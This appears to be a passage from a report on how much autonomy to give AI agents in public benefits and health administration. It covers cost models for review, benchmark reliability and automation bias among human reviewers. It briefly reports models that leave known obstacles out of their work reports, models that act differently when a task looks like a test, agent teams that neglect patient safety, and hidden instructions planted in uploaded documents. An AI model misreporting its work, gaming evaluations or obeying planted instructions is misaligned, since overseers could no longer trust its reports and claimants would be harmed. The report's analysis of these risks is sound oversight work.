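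The model also treats each error as separate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a similar model in which unreviewed errors affect later actions, as when a wrong income figure carries over into next year's claim. When errors carry over like this, the best policy can be to review only a portion of the actions of a given type, rather than all or none of them. In one example, it is worth reviewing about a fifth of the actions even though the expected harm per action is only a third of the cost of review. This model assumes that review catches every error, so it probably overstates the benefit of review.

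An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) warns that unrepresentative data can make clinical AI less accurate for underserved patients. If 10,000 benefit cases contain 100 errors, the overall error rate is 1%. But if 80 of those errors fall on 500 claimants whose documents are in another language, their error rate is 16%, while everyone else's is about 0.2%. For this group, letting the agent stop a benefit without review has an expected cost of $800 per case, so even a reviewer who catches one error in ten would be worth the $6. The harm may also exceed the sum of the cases, since hundreds of families in one neighbourhood could lose their income in the same month and turn to the same food bank.

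Some rights should be left out of the cost calculation. The model might show that skipping an explanation or a hearing is cheaper when a claim is worth only $50, but a right to be heard does not normally depend on the size of the claim. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws a related lesson from administrative law, that it may be best to rule out delegation entirely in some areas. A department can first rule out unacceptable options, then compare the costs of the rest. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* applies this approach to error rates, and does not allow a system to run automatically if it exceeds the limit for any critical type of error, however good its average. Showing that a system meets such a limit takes a lot of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that an error occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, testers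 need about 3,000 independent cases without that error.

The hardest problem may be harm that nobody measures. Yang and colleagues describe "silent failure", in which a system gradually becomes less useful while appearing to work normally, and incident reports are poorly suited to detecting it. A claimant who gives up after a confusing letter may never complain, so the agency records neither an error nor any harm. The agency knows what its reviewers cost because it pays them, but most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on other people. Its estimates are therefore likely to favour more autonomy. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, suggests that organisations under pressure to be productive keep delegating more. It recommends making the return of work to people a routine step that carries no stigma.

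### The dispute over high autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed research, surveys and product descriptions, and considered how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy, safety and equity. For example, errors can compound over several steps, and an agent connected to more systems gives attackers more to exploit. The researchers accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, can also grow with autonomy. Their conceptual analysis doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy.

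Mitchell and colleagues object to "fully autonomous" systems, which they define narrowly as those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. The county's screening agent uses a fixed set of tools, so it would be a "multi-step agent", one level below fully autonomous, even when it sends letters without approval. Mitchell and colleagues think systems that keep some human control offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and on what the people involved actually do.

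Advocates of human control cite a false alarm from 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example shows the need for independent evidence at least as much as the need for human involvement. A nurse who sees only the agent's summary of a patient has no independent evidence to check it against.

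*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) describes current government as having fragmented services, slow procedures and staff who spend their time moving cases along. It proposes that agents handle routine work from start to finish while officials deal with exceptions. In one example, the target is an agent that processes routine benefit claims with over 97% accuracy and explains its decisions in plain language. In the cost model, an error rate of 3% would lower the threshold for review from $1,000 to about $333, so an agent that only just met the target would still need a reviewer for many adverse decisions.

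Ilves and colleagues also ask when human approval becomes "an unnecessary overhead", and whether people who insist on a human should accept a longer wait. In emergencies, they expect agents to take the first steps before people have time to react, as software already does against some cyberattacks. The World Economic Forum also favours an "agentic state" but is more cautious about emergencies, and places public warnings and crisis coordination in its low-readiness group.

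The two papers don't discuss each other, but each makes arguments that respond to the other's. Ilves and colleagues would keep people as supervisors and let them contest or override high-risk decisions. They would also make a person or institution legally responsible for each agent and have services publish their error rates. They argue that fully logged decisions leave less room for corruption, which is a fair point against the assumption that human discretion is always benign. But they say they don't cover AI safety and ethics in depth, and they leave open what confidence thresholds and escalation rules would keep people in charge.

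Mitchell and colleagues question the promised efficiency of agents because finding and fixing a chain of an agent's errors can be slow and stressful. They add that consistent treatment can be unfair to people who need more help than others. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) strengthens their case, arguing that failure is a normal part of how agents work and that people can oversee them only if builders deliberately provide the means. Moving officials from handling cases to supervising agents doesn't guarantee good oversight. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB, 2026) is more optimistic. It suggests that governments could delegate whole processes and concentrate on oversight, but says this would first require stronger governance and redesigned processes.

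For most public services, the two sides disagree about how far below full autonomy to stay. Both could probably accept an agent that pays straightforward claims the same day and sends every proposed refusal to an official. They would be more likely to disagree if refusals arrived faster than officials could read them. Ilves and colleagues might let the agent decide more of them, while Mitchell and colleagues would presumably accept the delay or ask for more staff. The cost model can't settle that without real figures, but it does count against keeping the official and shortening the check to a few seconds, which adds the cost of review but prevents few errors.

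## How reliable are current agents at this work?

Whether an agent's actions need review depends partly on how often it is wrong, and few departments know that before they deploy one. Researchers estimate error rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct outcomes, usually in simulated software. The best agents now follow a written customer-service policy correctly in about 85% to 99% of test conversations. On longer health-care tasks, the best scores from spring 2026 were below 50%.

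### Health records

In *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), 12 models attempted 100 tasks based on real consultations between family doctors and specialists. Each task took about 27 tool calls, as the agent had to search a patient's record, decide what to do, place orders or prescriptions and write up its reasoning. The best model, GPT-5.5, fully completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single try, and Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%.

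Liu and colleagues compared these two models more closely and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent reached a sensible conclusion but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. GPT-5.5 therefore did not necessarily give dangerous advice more than half the time. When an agent failed to carry out an action, it had usually described the right order in its note but never placed it. A colleague who read the note could easily assume that the test had been ordered.

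Agents that only read records can also make mistakes. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a benchmark of 18,000 questions about patients' charts, lists claiming that something is absent after an incomplete search as one way an agent can fail. Screening lists depend on such claims, and an agent can't establish that a patient has had "no recent test" unless it has looked everywhere a result might be.

### Written policies, forms and eligibility

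In the widely used τ-bench tests, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and looks up and changes records under a written policy. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the policy and others require it to make a permitted change correctly. An agent in a benefits office would need to do both.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted these tests for Japan and ran 278 tasks three times each. Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 90.7% of airline attempts, 84.5% of retail attempts and 99.4% of telecom attempts. GLM-5.2, a model that organisations can run on their own computers, was within three percentage points of it in every category.

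Small differences between such scores mean little because the tests themselves contain errors. About 10% of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid, for example because nobody could solve them. The original scoring also excluded persistent empty replies, so one small model scored 93.3% on airline tasks despite ending half its attempts without an answer. Counting those as failures cut its score to 28.7%. Errors can also make an agent look worse. In the Japanese shop, an AI judge blamed the simulated customer for 36 of GLM-5.2's 63 failures and the agent for 23.

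Health administration has proved harder. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of models and agent software on 75 tasks, which agents had to complete by following a handbook of 1,290 documents. The tasks covered hospitals' requests for insurer approval, insurers' review of those requests, and care management, in which a nurse contacts patients and plans their care. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks on a single try. When agents had to work through all the tasks in one session, success fell to 3.8%, which is a good reason to start a new session for each case.

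The closest test of form filling is *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026). It has 135 tasks set in imitations of a health record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. Some tasks check whether the agent stops when a required document is missing. The best of seven agent set-ups, again with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of the tasks. But an openly available model that Bedi and colleagues trained on 100 tasks beat the best commercial agent on tasks the model had not seen. An agency that trains a model on many examples of its own work might therefore do better than these scores.

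There is less evidence on public benefits. The insurer reviews in χ-Bench are probably the nearest equivalent, since the agent compares a request with the rules and issues a decision. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) includes questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits, but answering a question is much less work than deciding a claim. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) draws on appeal records to check California's food-benefit decisions against the written rules. This method could help catch an agent's mistakes, but it does not measure how many an agent would make.

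Newer models would probably score higher on the three health-care tests. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are at least a generation behind GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5. The size of the improvement is harder to estimate, because success on one kind of work does not reliably predict success on another. GPT-5.5 led PhysicianBench by almost 15 points, but on χ-Bench it trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 7 points and succeeded in only 1.3% of its attempts at care management.

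### Why average accuracy is the wrong number

Two agents could each decide 80% of benefit claims correctly, yet only one of them might be a candidate for more autonomy. The first might always get ordinary claims right and always fail when the applicant is self-employed, while the second might have a one-in-five chance of getting any claim wrong. An office could let the first agent handle ordinary claims alone and send self-employed applicants to staff. No such rule would work for the second agent, because its errors could occur on any claim.

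An agent with an 80% average success rate might always succeed on the same 80% of tasks, or it might have an 80% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task. Testers can tell these agents apart by running each task three times. The first would succeed all three times on 80% of the tasks, and the second on about 51%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%. These figures are not error rates for office work, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that some model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong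 answers involved images. But they show that a model can be nearly perfect on average and still be unreliable on a noticeable share of simple questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the test over the previous six months, so this gap may be shrinking.

In the health-care tests, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time varies widely with the type of work:

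| Agent and work | One try | At least one of three tries | All three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, health-record tasks (Liu and colleagues) | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, insurer reviews (Chen and colleagues) | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, approval requests (Chen and colleagues) | 18.7% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, care management (Chen and colleagues) | 24.0% | 48.0% | 4.0% |

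On insurer reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 resembles the first imaginary agent. It solved 10 of the 25 tasks every time and almost never solved the others. On care management, it is closer to the second. It solved 12 of the 25 tasks at least once, but only one in all three attempts. The insurer reviews are a better candidate for autonomy, provided someone can work out in advance which cases the agent handles well. Consistency alone isn't enough, since an agent can also make the same mistake every time.

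A pass or fail mark can also hide inconsistency. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 health-record tasks five times each with identical inputs. At a typical randomness setting, one model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 28 of them, the runs differed in details such as a dose or a recorded value. Yet in 22 of the 43, the benchmark failed all five runs, so the verdict did not show that the orders had changed. Both models in the study were small, so the rates are weak evidence about leading models, but a department could use the same method on its own agent and compare the actions as well as the scores.

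### Chains of steps

Errors also add up within a case. Suppose that renewing a benefit takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so about 18 renewals in 100 would contain at least one error. To get 99 renewals in 100 right, the agent would need to be about 99.95% reliable at each step.

Agents' errors are not independent, so multiplying step reliabilities can underestimate how many tasks they complete. Tasks in HealthAdminBench have between 12 and 13 parts on average, and no agent got more than 82.8% of the parts right. If errors were independent and all tasks were the same length, at most about 9% of tasks would be completely correct. The best agent got 36.3% of tasks completely right, probably because its errors were concentrated in certain tasks and some tasks were shorter. Even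 so, a high score on single steps is poor evidence that an agent can finish a case.

Checks and retries can help a great deal. If a check after each step catches 90% of errors, and the agent then retries the step once with the same 99% chance of success, about 98% of the renewals come out right. If the check catches only half of the errors, about 90% do.

The agent could also stop and pass the case to a person whenever a check fails. With the 90% check, about 82 renewals in 100 would finish correctly, 16 or 17 would go to a person, and fewer than 2 would finish with an unnoticed error. The number of unnoticed errors matters more than the number of correct renewals when deciding how much autonomy to allow. False alarms would add to the staff's work, though. If the check wrongly stopped 2% of correct steps, it would interrupt about a third of the renewals that had no errors.

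Retries help less when the agent tends to repeat its mistakes. If GPT-5.5's tries on PhysicianBench had been independent, it would have solved about 85% of the tasks at least once in three tries, but it solved only 57.4%. Even when one try succeeds, a clinic would need some way of knowing which one. Retrying can also do harm if the first try has already taken effect, as when a claimant gets two payments.

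A good check uses evidence the agent did not produce, such as the record read back after a change. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the test software had reported some orders to the agent as successful when the real record server would have rejected them. The agent's own report is a weaker check. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

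### Why teams of agents check less

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a second agent could do the checking. It compared single agents with teams made up of the same model, using five of Anthropic's models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

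Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in a second task, building a news recommender that limits misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A department therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on different work.

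The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility. The agents mostly kept to their own part of the program. Teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, and when an agent noticed that patients would be harmed, it was less likely to try to fix the problem. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. This failure is hard to train away because people usually want agents to stay within their assignments.

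Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when Srinivasan and colleagues told the reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and for one agent to be responsible for meeting it, with permission to change any part of the program.

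The study covers only one company's models, and its tasks force a choice between safety and cost, which many office tasks do not. Still, the pattern could easily arise in the county's screening programme. If one agent compiles the list, another writes the letters and a third posts them, each can do its job properly without any of them checking whether the patient is still alive.

### What the tests leave out

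Most tests use cleaner records than a clinic has. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) compares agents on clean and deliberately degraded health records. On the degraded records, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 78.3% to 55.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 62.5% to 26.3%. A department whose records resemble the Alabama health centre's should expect a drop too, but the size of the drop will depend on the model and on what is wrong with the records.

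Unusual applicants are another problem, partly because past decisions are a poor guide to the right answer. The main US food-benefit programme has complex rules on income, deductions and who counts as part of a household, and a caseworker may ask for further documents. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) notes that many people who are refused because of a missed interview or a mistake on the form are eligible. An agent that wrongly refused the same people would score well if the agency tested it against its old decisions.

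Tests with cooperative simulated customers are weak evidence of how an agent will handle people who cheat. A real applicant might forge a payslip, or hide instructions to the agent in an uploaded document. Someone who finds a trick that works can use it again and tell others, so the error rate on honest claims can't be used to estimate losses from cheating. The models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, and the same OpenAI documentation reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

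Evidence from live use would be better, but there is little of it. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (Njei, Al-Ajlouni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies and found that most took place in simulations or laboratories and that few measured safety. Outside that review, evidence from live use includes Utah's experience with prescription renewals and some work in screening and outreach.

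Finally, an agent that passes its tests may make mistakes when the rules change. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build a working customer-service agent, using policies that its designers checked for consistency. The paper acknowledges that real requirements can be undocumented or contradictory, and that its test ends before anyone has to maintain the agent. A benefits agency may change its income limits every year, and an agent that passed in March could still apply the old limit in April. The agency therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the rules change, and to include claims that fall between the old and new limits.

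## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

An agent's errors do less harm if a reviewer stops them in time, and many governments rely on reviewers to do this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Another 14 stress that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's recommendations, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

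Green argues that these policies rest on abilities people don't reliably have. One problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation, as the county's nurse would by approving a letter to a dead man. A reviewer may also miss a problem because the system raised no alert, as the nurse would by never asking why a name was missing. People also overrule algorithms that are right. US judges often detain defendants whose risk scores support release, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green thinks the task itself is close to impossible, because agencies adopt an algorithm that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong.

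Green also argues that promising human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that informs what help job seekers get, but called it just a "second opinion" when people objected. Review can also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers shifting blame this way harmful even where review works. But the claim that review gives a false sense of security depends on how often reviewers fail, and the experiments have produced conflicting results on that.

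### Child welfare, hiring and lending

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a fault in a tool used to screen reports of possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County in the United States. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and since August 2016 the tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. It marks some high-risk calls as mandatory investigations, which a worker can decline only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the tool received wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of real values, and displayed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch to test whether the workers noticed.

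The workers chose to investigate 66% of the calls marked as mandatory, and 57% when the mark was wrong. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

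This is encouraging, but the workers still investigated most of the families whose mandatory mark was a mistake. Some of those decisions may have been right, since the score covers only part of what a worker has to consider. Many of the wrong scores were also only slightly wrong. The workers compensated for the tool's fault in individual cases but apparently didn't realise that it had one. De-Arteaga and colleagues think they might have realised this if the tool had displayed its inputs. A reviewer can therefore correct many individual errors without finding their common cause, which continues to produce more.

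The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a less reassuring result in 2023. It asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, and paid them more if they chose well. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. Some professionals worked without AI. Others had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

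Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals followed the generic and fair models equally often. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women. With the fair model, their gender bias disappeared but their nationality bias did not. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. So people can reject much of a system's advice and still adopt its bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

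Reviewers can also accept advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed. In experiments on evaluating teachers, participants did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. In a benefits office, an official with similar prejudices might approve an agent's refusal for one claimant and question the same refusal for another.

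### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Studies of clinicians have found some of the largest effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Being able to see the mammograms themselves was not enough to prevent these errors.

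Training doctors to use AI doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with doctors in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The group with flawed suggestions averaged 73.3%, significantly lower than the other group's 84.9%, according to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx. Since everyone in the trial had access to AI, it can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have unaided.

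*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were at the start.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, or statements with no basis in the case, from a medical language model called AMIE. They judged that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. Their assessments still contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it. They often described the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex. A false statement of that kind is probably easier to spot than a plausible but wrong rating of a mammogram.

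### Why the results differ

The type of decision seems to matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the right answer. When the task is to predict what people will do, the more common finding is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss a system after seeing it make mistakes. The radiologists and the hiring managers roughly fit this pattern. An agent in public services may do both kinds of work, such as checking whether a patient has had a bowel test and predicting whether a claimant will find work within six months.

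The Allegheny workers also had advantages. They had information from the call and could open the underlying records, which contained the correct values even when the tool had used wrong ones. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well. They might not, because less experienced clinicians tend to be more susceptible to wrong advice, though they may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of that gain.

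People also defer more when an output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Some outputs become harder to verify as they pass through a workflow, because assumptions and doubts drop out when one contributor summarises another's work. Eventually the person who approves the result can't see what it is based on. Hill (2026) calls this "qualification attrition" in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*. In the county, an agent might note that it found no bowel test at one laboratory and could not reach the other. If the next agent shortens this to "no recent test", even a more attentive nurse would approve the letter, because every step may look competent and the summary gives no reason to question it.

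The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. The cardiology trial compared doctors who had AI with doctors who did not. Hill cites a synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI together did no better, on average, than the better of the two alone, although results varied between tasks. Both findings can be true. A department deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to compare the reviewed agent with the agent alone, as well as with its unaided staff.

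None of these studies closely matches the job of approving an agent's actions. The participants made a decision themselves, with advice, whereas an approver receives a finished letter or record change and only has to approve it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of AI diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. The experiments also contain far more errors than a department would accept in practice. For example, suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. A reviewer who sees one error in 100 items has less practice at finding errors and more reason to expect that the next item is fine, so catch rates could be lower in routine work than in the experiments.

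### What an approval rate shows

A department can easily count how often its reviewers approve what an agent proposes, but it can't judge their attention from that rate unless it also knows how often the agent is wrong. If the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of its actions, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors would approve 99.4%, and someone who clicks without looking would approve 100%. If the agent is wrong in 20% of cases, a perfect reviewer would approve only 80%, so an approval rate of 99% would be alarming. The same applies to the rates at which physicians agree with a system, such as those from Utah's prescription renewals.

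Some European and British data-protection guidance treats a reviewer's constant agreement with a system as a sign that the decision is really automated. This is a reasonable warning, but Green objects to the idea that reviewers should regularly overrule a system to prove they are involved. If officials trust an algorithm so little that they expect to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. A target for rejections would also lead reviewers to block correct actions. If they had to reject 5% of the actions of an agent that is wrong in 1%, at least four in five rejections would be mistakes.

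Changes over time are more informative. Approval fatigue, a decline in care as requests pile up, could appear as shorter reviews late in a shift or after several weeks in the job. A nurse who releases 400 letters in one minute has clearly not read them. A long review is weaker evidence of careful reading, since the nurse may have been on the phone. The surest test is to check how reviewers handle cases whose right answer the department already knows.

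### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each. That is about 333 hours of review a day, which would take 42 people working eight hours without a break, or 56 if each can realistically review for six hours. If 1% of the actions are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 40 errors a day still get through.

Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they wrongly stop 1% of the 9,900 correct actions each day, they make 99 mistaken rejections, more than the 60 errors they catch. A day's delay may be harmless for a reminder, but not for an emergency payment.

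Human review costs more per error caught as the agent improves. Each of the 42 reviewers checks 240 actions a day, of which two or three are initially wrong. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, each reviewer will get one wrong action about every four days. Even if reviewers still catch 60% of errors, the department will then pay for about seven days of review per error caught, up from less than one. Reviewers would find it hard to stay alert, and the cost would be hard to justify unless the errors were very serious.

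The department could instead concentrate review on the actions most likely to do harm. Suppose it can identify 1,000 risky actions a day, such as refusals and changes to the health record, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. The catch rates below are assumptions that favour slower review.

| Review policy | Full-time reviewers | Assumed catch rate | Errors missed per day | Missed among risky actions |
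|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions, 2 minutes each | 42 | 60% | 40 | 24 |
| All 10,000 actions, 20 seconds each | 7 | 10% | 90 | 54 |
| Only the 1,000 risky actions, 10 minutes each | 21 | 90% | 46 | 6 |

The last policy uses half the staff and misses slightly more errors in total, but far fewer of those that matter most. It depends on the department sorting the actions correctly in advance, and it leaves 9,000 actions unread. Reading a random 200 of these each day would take one more reviewer and give some warning if the error rate among the unread actions rose. The earlier cost model supports the same approach, because the value of a review depends on the harm it prevents.

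### Keeping the responsibility after losing the task

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. Most expected agents to save time on documentation, scheduling and referrals, and some hoped this would give them more time with patients. But they also expected new work in checking what the agent had done, correcting it and handling the cases it could not.

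The physicians and nurses did not expect that handing a task to an agent would also hand over responsibility for it. Physicians said they would have to answer for a bad outcome even if the system had made the decision. Nurses pointed out that a patient harmed by an agent's mistake would come to them. One nurse thought it would become hard to stop thinking about work after a shift, because the system would keep running in the background and might need someone to step in. The same nurse feared that people would stop questioning a system that usually works.

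These expectations come from a small group of volunteers, few of whom could have had much experience with agents. Still, the worry about responsibility has some basis. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in US malpractice law, under which doctors can be blamed for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Based on interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and others in the United States, the paper concludes that health-care agents currently work under near-total human oversight, despite being marketed as autonomous. A clinician can therefore be blamed for almost everything an agent does, including errors that no reviewer could have seen.

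The county's nurses may also lose the knowledge they gained from compiling the screening lists themselves. After a few years, the department's reviewer could be responsible for the list but no longer able to tell whether it is right.

### What might make review work better

One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's decisions, and counts it among the more promising ideas. But it takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it suits a small number of serious decisions. When a benefit might be ended, for example, the official could read the file and write down a decision before seeing the agent's. A department could do the same with a random sample of routine cases, which would also give it an independent estimate of the agent's error rate.

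Another option is to tell reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it seriously wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on the average judgement of three different language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped. Using models from different families may matter, because teams built from a single model did not reliably benefit from reviewing each other's work. Even with different models, the rating could mislead reviewers if all three make the same mistake and wrong advice is rated green.

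Explanations of a system's output seem to help reviewers less than expected. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust a system more, even when it was wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment also had an explanation, which showed how each characteristic had affected the model's grade. A link to the original laboratory result would probably help the nurse more than a paragraph from the agent justifying its conclusion. Training helps somewhat, but Green notes that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

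Departments can also plant known errors among the real cases, as the researchers did in the clinical trials. Planting 20 a day for five days would add only 0.2% to the workload of the department in the capacity example. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software must remove it before it takes effect. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, because a letter addressed to "Health City" is easier to catch than a missing test result. The trials used planted errors to measure performance, so they don't show whether planting them keeps reviewers alert over months. The method is also of little use for omissions that reviewers can't see. If a department secretly deleted 20 names from the screening list, a nurse who sees only the list would have almost no chance of noticing.

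Reviewers also need enough time and the power to refuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance, while having to answer for a decision reduced automation bias. In follow-up interviews with 13 professionals from the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to overrule the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. The German physicians and nurses also asked for clear rules on what an agent may do alone and a say in how it is introduced.

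Many workflows make it harder to reject a system's recommendation than to approve it. The Allegheny workers needed a supervisor's permission to decline a mandatory investigation. They often got it, but a busier or more junior reviewer might not ask. A benefits office could even this out by asking for a written reason whether an official approves or rejects an adverse decision. It could also count time spent on rejections as normal work in staff targets.

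Green would go further. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and get approval after public review. This would be slow, and a full trial for every routine letter would be excessive, but most departments could run a test that plants errors for a week. If the county's nurses caught only 10 in 100, hiring more nurses to review at the same speed would not help much, and the department would do better to limit what the agent can send or change.

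## How is a supervised and auditable workflow built?

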